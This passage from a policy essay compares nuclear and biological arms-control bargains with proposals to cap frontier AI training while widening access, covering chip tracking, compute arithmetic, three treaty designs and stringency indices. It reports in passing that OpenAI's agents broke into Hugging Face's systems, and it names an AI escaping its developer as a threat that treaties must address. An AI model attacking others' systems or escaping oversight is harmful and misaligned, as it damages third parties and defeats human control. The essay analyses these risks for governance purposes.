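The immediate cause was a dispute about Iran. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* cites diplomats who said the United States insisted on criticising Iran in the text. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under international inspection. In 2022 Russia had objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant. These failures alone don't prove that the bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states has collapsed, because a war could have derailed a conference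 on almost any subject.

The contents of the failed draft are better evidence. Inter Press Service reported that the final version weakened much of the language on nuclear states' obligations, including disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blamed the "intransigence" of the five nuclear-weapon states for the lack of new commitments. That is unsurprising from a group that campaigns for arms control, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also faulted the five states' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. Even a successful conference would have produced little. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), by the Association's director, Kimball, called the proposed text "very modest" and said it would mainly have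 reaffirmed decisions from earlier conferences.

Non-nuclear states still make this demand. In October 2026 a General Assembly committee backed a Japanese resolution calling on the nuclear-weapon states to "fully implement their obligations" to negotiate. Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) gives the vote as 150 to 7, with 25 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and the United States and France abstained.

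### Why the ban on newcomers worked better

Nine countries have nuclear weapons today. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. All four newcomers since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are now outside it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Some countries would have gone without the bomb anyway, but inspections and export rules surely made it harder to get.

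The treaty's record on existing arsenals is mixed. The world's stock of warheads rose from nearly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986, and has since fallen to around 12,000. The fall came mostly from the end of the Cold War and from agreements between Washington and Moscow. No non-nuclear state could have forced it. The last treaty that capped both countries' long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

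Part of the difference comes from how the NPT was drafted. An inspector can check whether a country has diverted plutonium, but can't easily prove that it negotiated in bad faith. Suppliers also needed nobody else's consent to refuse a sale. And the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions on a country seeking the bomb, gives a veto to the same five states that the NPT allows to keep theirs.

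Even at the height of their rivalry, neither superpower wanted a nuclear-armed West Germany or a dozen new nuclear powers, and most non-nuclear states didn't want that either. But ending the arms race would have required each superpower to give up an advantage that it feared the other might keep.

The non-nuclear states then gave up their best means of pressure. The treaty was originally to last 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely in return for political promises that included a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, which has still not come into force. States that accept limits on access to AI in exchange for a future limit on building it would take a similar risk unless both limits began together or the access limits expired.

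### The same dispute about biology

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, requires every member to give up biological weapons and exempts no country. Article III forbids members to pass such weapons to anyone or to help anyone make them, while Article X commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful purposes.

A fermenter can grow vaccine or anthrax, so Articles III and X conflict when a country wants to export one. The Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons, coordinates export licences for dangerous germs, chemicals and the equipment for handling them. Its members regard the licences as a way of meeting Article III. Critics in the Non-Aligned Movement, a large grouping of mostly developing countries, call them discriminatory and contrary to Article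 X, and some have long sought a mechanism to enforce that article.

So treating states equally on weapons did not end the dispute over access. A cap on AI training that applied equally to American and Chinese companies and everyone else would remove one grievance, but poorer states could still object to being refused chips.

The convention's ban on building has a different weakness, the lack of inspectors. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have added inspections.

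### Two votes in 2024

Recent UN votes on two subjects allow a rough test of whether governments still want the same combination. The first is autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The second is the "peaceful uses" of technology, on which China has put forward a resolution four times since 2021.

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) passed on 2 December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. It arranged more talks but did not ban the weapons. On the same day the Assembly adopted China's resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2024), by 105 votes to 53, with 24 abstentions. China's resolution urges states to drop any restrictions that break their obligations and objects to "undue and increasing restrictions on exports",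 especially to developing countries. It also welcomes the proposed mechanism for Article X of the biological weapons treaty.

The table compares votes on China's text with the final votes on autonomous weapons. For China's text, it uses the vote in a UN General Assembly committee on 6 November, when the text passed by 102 to 53, with 25 abstentions. The committee's report lists every country's vote, while the official record of the final vote on the text gives only totals.

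| Vote on "peaceful uses" | For the autonomous weapons resolution | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For (102) | 89 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Against (53) | 45 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Abstained (25) | 23 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Did not vote (13) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Eighty-nine states backed both resolutions, and none of them is home to a frontier developer. Madagascar later told the UN that it had meant to support China's resolution, which would make the total 90. Of the two countries that do have frontier developers, the United States supported the resolution on autonomous weapons and opposed China's, while China supported its own and abstained on the other.

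The overlap of 89 states gives the hypothesis little support. Because 86% of all UN members voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons, about 88 of the 102 supporters of China's text would have backed it even if the two votes were unrelated. The overlap shows that many governments see no conflict between the two positions, but not that wanting one makes a government more likely to want the other.

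The votes against China's text are stronger evidence against the hypothesis. Apart from the United States, all 52 opponents lack frontier developers. They include Japan, South Korea, Switzerland and every member of the EU, and many belong to the suppliers' groups whose export controls the text criticises. Rich allies thus sided with the United States on access, as their interests would suggest. Opponents without frontier developers make up more than a quarter of the UN's members, so states without frontier developers can't be treated as a bloc that wants export controls loosened.

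The committee also voted separately on the complaint about export restrictions, and kept it by 87 to 53, with 22 abstentions. Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates abstained on the complaint but supported the full text. Singapore and the Emirates were buying advanced American chips, which may explain why they abstained. Seventy-seven states supported both this complaint and the resolution on autonomous weapons, although Côte d'Ivoire later said it had meant to abstain on the complaint.

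The previous section coded September 2026 speeches by nine governments. Five of those governments backed both resolutions: Bangladesh, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Nigeria, Pakistan and South Africa. Nigeria and Pakistan also co-sponsored China's text. Argentina and Türkiye opposed it, while India and Barbados abstained. The votes therefore show positions that governments left out of their speeches, at least on access.

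Still, neither resolution is about frontier AI. Limits on autonomous weapons would not restrict the training of commercial AI models, and China's resolution covers materials, equipment and technology in general without mentioning AI. Some governments may also have voted for it to please China, which is a target of American chip controls and so had its own reasons for proposing it.

### How the votes changed

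Support for China's text has grown. In 2021 it passed by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly. In 2024 it passed by 105 votes to 53, so it had won over states that had abstained or not voted. China submitted it again in 2026. Yicai's *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026) reported that a committee approved it at the end of October. In December, *중국 제출 결의안, 유엔총회서 또다시 압도적 찬성 통과* (2026), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, described its adoption by the full Assembly as overwhelming, though the 105 votes in 2024 came from only just over half of the UN's members.

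The states that have withheld support for resolutions on autonomous weapons have often been those that expect to have such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2024) reports that four states voted against the first resolution in December 2023 (Belarus, India, Mali and Russia) and that India has invested heavily in military AI. China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, which abstained, have also invested heavily in it. India abstained in 2024. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* apparently refers to the committee vote of October 2026, which would mean that support has barely changed.

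That support hasn't produced a treaty. In November 2026 the 128 members of the UN convention on certain conventional weapons met in Geneva, where any one of them could block a decision. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reported that nearly 100 wanted a binding treaty soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The United States had voted for the resolution in 2024, when doing so placed no obligations on it. The members agreed to work towards an accord by 2028, and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) noted that it might not be legally binding.

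Pakistan has joined the demands for limits and for access more explicitly than most states. When the first resolution on autonomous weapons reached the committee in 2023, Pakistan asked for a new protocol with "prohibitions and regulations" and, in the same speech, endorsed China's position on peaceful uses. Its 2025 statement to the Disarmament Commission proposed guidelines on military AI that would address proliferation "while ensuring equitable access to peaceful AI uses". This proposal applies the nuclear bargain to AI, though Pakistan was again asking for limits on weapons, not on commercial training.

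### Where the comparison with AI fails

The nuclear record probably overstates how readily states without frontier developers would support limits on building. A cap on training would delay benefits to ordinary users, whereas a cap on warheads never reduced anyone's electricity supply. Frontier AI models are commercial products, and the model a government fears may also be the one its hospitals want to buy.

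Model weights also differ from nuclear weapons in that they can be copied at almost no cost. A country that gives away a bomb has one fewer, and inspectors can weigh plutonium, of which the International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one weapon. A nuclear export control can slow a programme for decades even if some equipment gets through, but a single leak of a model's weights could make later restrictions on that model useless. Chips are more like uranium, since they are physical and suppliers can count them, but manufacturers sell them in enormous numbers for ordinary commercial use.

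Nuclear negotiators also had a rough line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most power stations run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons usually need about 90%. The line is imperfect because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb, and much of the dispute with Iran has been about that risk. Governments haven't agreed on even a rough line for AI. A model that helps engineers find and repair flaws in a hospital's software can also help criminals find them.

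This makes an AI version of Article IV hard to write. Non-nuclear states could demand reactors and renounce bombs in the same treaty because the two were easy to tell apart. Anyone proposing a similar bargain for AI would have to specify which models are the equivalent of reactors, and keep revising that list as models improve.

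## Can building be limited while access is widened?

Even if governments agreed on a list of safe models, their bargain could still fail for technical reasons. The measures that enforce a cap on training might also keep people from using AI, or wider access might help people break the cap. How serious these problems are depends on the kind of access. Hospitals can use existing models without weakening a cap, but large numbers of untracked chips would weaken it a great deal.

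### Finding the chips

A government can't tell whether a company is keeping to a cap unless it knows where the company's chips are. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, therefore put chip tracking at the centre of their draft treaty. Each member would have 120 days to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) and place it in a facility open to inspectors.

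The number 16 follows from the treaty's cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Sixteen H100s running nonstop would need about two years to reach the cap, so a cheat with a smaller hidden cluster would gain little. The difficulty is finding clusters this small. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100.

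A higher cap would require much less searching. By the same arithmetic, 1,600 H100s would take two years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so inspectors could ignore smaller clusters if a treaty set its cap at that level. A university in Nairobi with 100 chips would have to submit them to inspection under the lower cap but not under the higher one. With today's inspection methods, a stricter limit on building also means stricter conditions on owning chips.

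Still, tracking a chip is different from refusing to sell it. The draft presumes that members may sell AI chips to one another. Owners would keep their chips but would have to give 14 days' notice before moving them, and some would have to install a small cluster in a larger data centre and use it over the internet. A clinic that pays for a hosted model would not notice these requirements.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables could prevent training while still allowing ordinary use. If inspectors couldn't be sure what a facility was doing, the draft would require its operator to switch the chips off, and ordinary users would lose access. Scher and colleagues admit that research on these checks is at an early stage.

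Countries outside the treaty would fare much worse. Members would normally refuse to sell them AI chips. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, but the draft's commentary says that members could withdraw that access too.

### How newcomers reach the cap

Suppose that a treaty caps training at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that a newcomer owns 10,000 H100s. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, a run at the cap would take:

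10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 2.5 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, or about 289 days

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation. If they cut the amount needed to a third each year, after two years the newcomer would need only a ninth as much, and the same chips would finish in about 32 days. Or the newcomer could take the full 289 days and use about 1,100 chips, which at the price above would cost about $35 million instead of $310 million.

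| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time on 10,000 chips, two years later | Chips needed to finish in 289 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 10,000 |
| Twofold | 72 days | 2,500 |
| Threefold | 32 days | 1,100 |
| Fivefold | 12 days | 400 |

Scher and colleagues use the threefold rate, which comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues. The twofold and fivefold rates are assumptions, included to show how much the results depend on the rate. Progress is uneven. Ho and colleagues estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the calculation needed by a factor of 7.2. If AI systems take over much of the research, even the fivefold rate could be too low.

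Followers are already close behind. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That figure doesn't measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, but some of the best Chinese models are open-weight. One is GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. According to *U.S.' restriction on Chinese open-source models access could risk falling behind rivals* (ECNS, 2026), an article from a Chinese state news agency, it performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

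Under a fixed cap, the leaders could no longer extend their lead by using more computing power, so the followers would probably get even closer. Anyone choosing a cap should therefore ask whether they could tolerate many actors having models that strong. Finke points out that better data and algorithms would also keep improving models trained at the limit.

More chips in more countries would also shorten the warning time. Finke considers a country outside the treaty that acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier facility so far took about four months to build, so he would let members leave the treaty on four months' notice, in time to respond. They would have less warning if the country's chips were already installed.

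One response is to lower the cap every year. At the threefold rate, a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> would have to fall to about 10<sup>25</sup> after two years to hold abilities steady. The size of cluster that inspectors ignore would also have to fall. Under the draft treaty's lower cap of 10<sup>24</sup>, that size would fall from 16 H100s to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

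They would ban the research instead. Their draft restricts work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for research on AI itself, so inspectors could interview some of them and keep track of where they work.

The draft's research ban conflicts with wider access more directly than any of its other provisions. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. A method that made training ten times cheaper could let a university in São Paulo build its own general-purpose model, and the ban is meant to prevent such discoveries. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. A poorer country could therefore keep using AI and adapting it to local needs, but would have little chance of catching up as a builder.

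### Weights that nobody can recall

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and had published the weights of many of them, so no treaty could retrieve all the copies. In August 2026 the US government was reportedly considering new restrictions on Chinese models, and supporters of open models replied that the restrictions would not stop the weights from circulating, ECNS reported.

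Scher and colleagues accept that people will keep using these models, but try to limit how much anyone can improve them. Their draft forbids further training of an existing model beyond 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a tenth of the cap for new models. This lower limit is harder to enforce than the main cap, because a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could do that much training in about 73 days.

Most local adaptation would still be allowed, since training below 10<sup>22</sup> operations needs no permission. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of one). A team could therefore, without telling anyone, train an open model with 70 billion weights on about 24 billion tokens, more text than English Wikipedia contains. A larger project would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.

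People can also get more out of a model without further training, by connecting it to better tools or letting it work longer on each problem. Neither changes the weights, so a limit on training doesn't apply. Before publishing a model, a developer can test it only with the methods known at the time. If someone finds a better method a year later, the model may pass a capability threshold that it was safely below at release.

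The safest rule would be to publish only models well below the threshold. But how far below is a guess, and a wide margin would keep some useful models from the countries that rely most on open weights.

### What a working cap makes safer

A cap also makes wide access easier to defend. If nobody has trained a model that can design a pathogen, nobody can leak one, and governments have less reason to restrict access to the models that do exist.

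Scher and colleagues argue that checking that nobody is training a new model is much easier than checking what everyone is doing with a finished one. Once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe in ordinary use, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Stopping training before that point would let people keep using today's models with fewer controls.

This argument gets weaker the longer governments wait. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. A year later, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra "critical" for cyberattacks. A cap at today's frontier might limit how many more models become too dangerous to share, but some already are, so some access limits would have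 to stay.

A cap below the frontier raises a fairness problem. The draft treaty would let people keep using older models that exceed its cap. An American company could keep selling a model that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, while a Brazilian company could use at most a hundredth as many to train a competitor. The same cap would apply to both, but it would protect the American company's lead, much as the nuclear bargain protected five countries' arsenals.

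The draft's articles on training and chips don't give other members a right to use the older models. A state without frontier developers would be wise to ask for that right in writing before accepting a low cap.

### Which forms of access fit a cap

| What the user gets | How it could undermine a cap | What would make it compatible | Can the supplier withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted model | Distillation | Limits on copying answers in bulk | Yes, at once |
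| Hosted chips | A hidden training run | A provider that reports and stops large runs | Yes, at once |
| Owned chips | A hidden training run | Registration, and inspection above a certain size | Only if the chips have remote locks |
| Weights | Further training | Release below a capability threshold, and limits on further training | No |

Hosted models are best suited to widening access while limiting building. A school or hospital can send millions of questions to one without coming any closer to training a frontier system. A company could use the answers to train a rival model by distillation, but that training would also count towards the cap.

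Hosted chips fit almost as well if providers share information. Otherwise, a customer could divide a large run among several providers so that none saw anything suspicious, though slow connections between data centres would make this difficult. The draft treaty would also make all three governments responsible when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

Owning chips is compatible with a cap only if the owner accepts some inspection, and publishing a model's weights is compatible with one only if the model is weak enough to be safe for anyone to have. So the forms of access that give a country the most independence are the hardest to reconcile with a cap.

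### What three proposals would leave open

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the strictest of three prominent proposals on building. The other two rely more on controlling chips.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier AI, and only countries that met them could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips. The agency would also promote research and the sharing of benefits.

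Belfield would introduce this in four steps. Governments would first give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owner. They would then track chips as they changed hands and carry out random audits. In the third step, they would require security features on the chips, and in the last, they would withhold chips from countries that had not joined. The rules would cover less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so they would not affect phones or ordinary servers.

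The agreement contains no worldwide cap on training. National regulators would review the risks of each frontier run in advance, and might eventually gain the power to refuse it.

Belfield acknowledges that withholding chips encourages smuggling, research into training with fewer chips, and rival chip industries. Excluded countries could call the agreement as unfair as the nuclear treaty, and he thinks Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent it. He replies that American export controls already affect the whole world, and that his agreement would at least show excluded countries how to qualify. That is a good answer for China but a less convincing one for Switzerland or Poland. They face no national quota now that the United States has dropped the AI Diffusion Framework, so the agreement would add conditions for them.

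*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on rival powers to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. It does not propose a cap by treaty. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, it proposes that exporters get a licence for each sale of advanced chips and record where the chips go. Buyers with good records could get exemptions if they reported every time they resold or moved the chips. Governments would also agree never to let anyone publish the weights of a model that matched an expert virologist's skills.

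| | Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on building | Cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations and a ban on some research | National review of frontier runs | Threat of sabotage by rival powers |
| Hosted models | Existing ones stay available | No general ban | Available with safeguards and customer checks |
| Advanced chips | Members may buy them, with inspection above 16 H100s | Large quantities only for countries that meet the standards | Licensed buyers, with tracking |
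| Weights | Existing ones stay in use, with limits on further training | Regulators could block a risky release | No release at the level of an expert virologist |
| Who decides | The United States and China, each with a veto | An agency, probably of American allies | Mainly the governments that license exports |

A country that only wants to use AI could accept any of the three arrangements. Its main risk under the draft treaty is that models stop improving, while under the other two it is that a supplier or licensing office denies it access.

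A country that hopes to build its own models would do worst under the draft treaty. Belfield's agreement would probably suit a rich ally with a capable regulator, such as South Korea. To import chips in bulk, Malawi would first have to create an office that could judge frontier training runs, and it has no other reason to create one. But Malawi probably wouldn't need that many chips, and the agreement wouldn't restrict small purchases.

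The draft treaty is also the most explicit about who would be in charge. The United States and China would form its Executive Council and could admit other members. They could also invite other countries to take part in the council's discussions without voting.

### Restricting access without a cap

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues for controlling access and relying on deterrence to limit building, because governments and terrorists differ in what can restrain them. A government racing for superintelligence needs data centres and power stations, which its rivals can attack, so threats may restrain it. A terrorist group has little to threaten, so the surest way to stop it is to keep the means of attack out of its reach. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that attackers have the advantage in bioterrorism, and that publishing one sufficiently dangerous model could therefore do permanent harm.

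They expect a cap to fail because armed forces want the abilities it would forbid, and because each side would suspect the other of training in secret. Access controls require less trust. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped secure Russia's nuclear material because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. They hope Washington and Beijing would track chips for the same reason.

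According to the Carnegie Endowment, Americans who favour tight controls also worry that a race among three or four countries would leave less time for testing and safeguards than a race between two. By this reasoning, limiting access slows frontier development by keeping new developers out.

Critics answer, according to the same 2024 analysis, that American limits on commercial satellite exports may have helped foreign competitors grow, and that limits on AI could do the same. Saudi Arabia, which had trouble buying advanced American chips, invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now called Z.ai. Critics also warn that India and the United Arab Emirates might stop cooperating on safety if the United States denied them chips and models. They grant that controls can delay competitors, but expect the delay to be short and expensive.

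Supporters of a cap have a different objection, which is that keeping chips from everyone else does not restrain a company that already has them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, belonged to OpenAI. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies mostly on the threat of sabotage to address this danger, but few governments could carry out such sabotage. A country that hosted a frontier data centre might even become a target of it. The possible attacks range from spying to physical strikes, although Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think strikes are probably unnecessary.

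Their doubts about checking compliance with a cap also fit poorly with their own plans for chips. They want cameras that show whether anyone has moved a chip, and chips that report their location and will not train a model without permission. If these tools worked, inspectors could also use them to enforce a cap. The tools may not work against a superpower, which has far more means of cheating than a smuggler. But governments that had built such a system to control access would already have much of what they need to enforce a cap.

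Restricting access alone makes most sense against bioterrorism, where a terrorist with a single copy of a model could have enough to carry out an attack. It makes little sense against a system that escapes from its own developer. A government that takes both dangers seriously would want some limits on building and some on access, whether or not it had a frontier developer.

### Who holds the off switch

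Hosted access works well with a cap on building because the provider can cut it off, but this also makes it risky to depend on, as the June 2026 directive showed. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that if the United States refused to operate data centres in some countries, China could offer those countries more control than a remote American service would.

A government could own the chips, the building and the power station and still depend on Washington or Beijing to keep the machines running. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows for remote locks, so that the Executive Council could disable chips whose use it couldn't verify. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a similar lock to the one that disables a stolen iPhone.

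Some Americans have the opposite fear, that a host country could copy a model or seize a data centre. The Carnegie Endowment cites Egypt's 1956 seizure of the Suez Canal as a parallel. Both sides want control of the machines in a crisis, but only one can have it.

A treaty could reduce the problem by limiting when a supplier may cut off a country's access. If the only permitted reason were a breach of the training cap, a health ministry would have less reason to fear losing access over an unrelated trade dispute. The supplier's government would have to accept this limit on its power, and the United States has shown no sign of wanting to.

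Governments could also share control. Finke describes proposals in which they hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and any of them could halt development by withholding its key. If Kenya held a key to American data centres, it would have real influence over frontier AI for the first time. But any keyholder could halt development over a grievance unrelated to safety, so the developers' home states would probably refuse.

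### Hugging Face's defence of open models

A country that holds a model's weights and has chips that can't be locked remotely doesn't have this problem. That independence mattered to Hugging Face during the July attack. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, defended open models at the Security Council in September.

*Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents carried out about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face's systems. Delangue's team at Hugging Face first tried closed models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers, so the team turned to a version of GLM-5.2 that Nvidia had adapted. ECNS reported that Delangue told Fortune open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission".

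Delangue told the Council that "the biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI". He meant the gaps between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He expects more attacks to come from closed systems and more defences to rely on open ones, according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council on Risks* (2026).

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and this was only one attack. A closed model without the usual safeguards might have worked just as well if the developer had already approved Hugging Face as a user. But approval takes time, and a small country's health ministry is unlikely to be among the first approved.

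Attackers can download open models too. Scher and colleagues think that defenders may eventually secure all critical computer systems, but that attackers could have the advantage until then. They worry more about biology, because designing a pathogen may remain much easier than protecting everyone from it. This suggests a more permissive rule for models that find software flaws than for models that can help make pathogens, but one model can often do both. A developer could try to remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model before publishing its weights, but users might be able to train some of it back in.

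Stanciuc reports that Delangue also wants developers to be required to disclose incidents and share complete records of what their agents did. Such requirements are compatible with open weights, and so are some caps. GLM-5.2 already existed when the agents attacked, so a cap on new training would have left it available to Delangue's team, but a ban on publishing models of that strength could have kept it from them.

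## Is stringency a single quantity?

One agreement could cap training without restricting the publication of model weights, while another could ban publishing strong models without capping training. Which is stricter depends on how much the person comparing them cares about each kind of limit. This is true of many pairs of agreements, so stringency is not a single quantity by which all agreements can be ranked.

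### Two scores

Suppose a panel of experts gives every regime (a whole set of limits) two scores from 0 to 10, one for building and one for access. On building, 0 means developers may train anything, and 10 means nobody may train a general-purpose model. On access, 0 means anyone may obtain any chips, weights or services, and 10 means none of these may pass to another party. A mixed rule, such as mandatory testing before release, adds to both scores.

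One regime *dominates* another if it scores at least as high on both kinds of limit and higher on at least one. The first regime is then stricter, however much importance each kind is given. For example, the June 2026 directive tightened access to two of Anthropic's models without changing what anyone could train, so American limits were stricter on any view for 18 days. Most binding American changes so far have affected only access, which may be why people talk about "stricter" and "looser" AI rules without much trouble.

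A negotiated package is more likely to be hard to rank on a single scale of stringency, because it can tighten one kind of limit in exchange for loosening the other. Regime A scores 8 for limits on building and 2 for limits on access, with a low cap on training and nearly free trade in chips and models. Regime B scores 3 and 7, with mild limits on training and tight control over who gets chips and models, so neither regime is stricter on both.

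To rank them anyway, the panel could give building limits a weight *w* between 0 and 1, give access limits the rest, and add up:

A: 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*

B: 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*

A has the higher total only if 2 + 6*w* is more than 7 − 4*w*, which means that *w* must be above 0.5.

| Weight on building limits | Total for A | Total for B | Stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.8 | 5.8 | B |
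| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | Neither |
| 0.7 | 6.2 | 4.2 | A |

Someone who mainly fears a system escaping its developer might choose a weight of 0.7, and someone who mainly fears terrorists might choose 0.3. They would rank the regimes in opposite orders because the ranking depends on the weight.

*Ratings and rankings* (2011), a study of composite indices, explains that the ratio of two weights sets the rate at which a gain in one component makes up for a loss in the other. With a weight of 0.75 on building and 0.25 on access, losing one point on building lowers the combined score as much as losing three on access. Neither regime gives the panel a basis for choosing that rate.

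Even if everyone accepted equal weights, they could still disagree about how to combine the scores. The ordinary average gives A and B the same result. The geometric mean, which multiplies the two scores and takes the square root, gives 4 to A and about 4.6 to B. Judging each regime by its lower score also favours B, and would make sense if a low score on either measure were enough to allow a catastrophe. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) shows how much such choices can change a ranking. A country with a high income and almost no environmental achievement ranked first out of ten under one method of measuring well-being, and last or nearly last under several others.

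Adding the scores also assumes that a point represents the same amount of strictness everywhere on both scales. *Alternative versions of the global competitive industrial performance ranking* (2016) argues that anyone using a weighted sum has to justify the addition as well as the weights. If the panel redrew the top of its access scale so that B's 7 became a 9, without changing the order of any two regimes on access, B's total would now be higher than A's at equal weights.

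That kind of change doesn't affect dominance, because dominance uses only the order of the scores. *Machine Learning and Data Analysis Using Posets* (2024) notes that such comparisons in general need neither weights nor a common scale. However, dominance leaves some pairs unranked, and would leave about half of all pairs unranked if the two scores were unrelated.

### How economists measure environmental rules

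Economists faced this problem earlier, when they tried to find out whether strict pollution rules drive factories abroad. *Measuring the Stringency of Environmental Regulations* (Brunel and Levinson, 2016) identifies four conceptual obstacles that better data alone would not remove.

- Multidimensionality: a country can be strict about air and lax about water.
- Simultaneity: rules affect pollution, but pollution also affects rules, so a dirty country may have strict rules because it is dirty.
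- Industrial composition: the same rule costs more in a country full of steelworks than in one full of banks.
- Capital vintage: regulators often treat new plants more strictly than old ones, so the age of a country's factories affects how tightly its rules bind.

All four have counterparts in AI. The first is the split between limits on building AI and limits on access to it. Second, OpenAI's pauses followed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, so a period of unusual restraint was also a sign of danger. Third, a cap on training would cost California far more than Peru. Fourth, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using older models that exceed its cap.

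Brunel and Levinson still describe the ideal as a "theoretically motivated, tractable, single measure", and find that few approaches come close to it.

The best-known attempt to measure stringency as a single number is the environmental policy index of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Measuring Environmental Policy Stringency in OECD Countries* (Botta and Koźluk, 2014) introduced the index and called it a simplification of a multidimensional reality. *Measuring environmental policy stringency in OECD countries* (Kruse, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) updated it to cover 13 policies in 40 countries. A country scores 0 for a policy it doesn't have and, for most policies, 6 if its version is among the most demanding tenth in the data. Scores of 1 to 5 correspond to five equal bands in between.

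Kruse and colleagues then sort the policies into three groups: taxes and tradable certificates, emission standards, and support for clean technology. Each group counts for a third of the index, and the policies in a group share its weight. Government spending on clean energy research counts for 16.5% of the index and a carbon tax for 5.5%, mostly because the tax shares its group with five other policies. Counting a research budget as stringency is also a little odd, since it doesn't restrict anyone.

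These choices affect the findings. Between 2010 and 2020, the average score in OECD countries rose by 11%. Excluding technology support, the average of the other two policy groups rose by about 20%. So whether environmental policy nearly stalled in that decade depends partly on whether subsidies count.

Kruse and colleagues deal with this sensibly. They designed each group to work as an indicator on its own, and planned to publish the separate scores so that other researchers could choose different weights. But people tend to report the single number without its caveats. OECD's *How stringent are environmental policies*, a web page for general readers, names France, Switzerland, Luxembourg and Finland as the countries with the most stringent policies.

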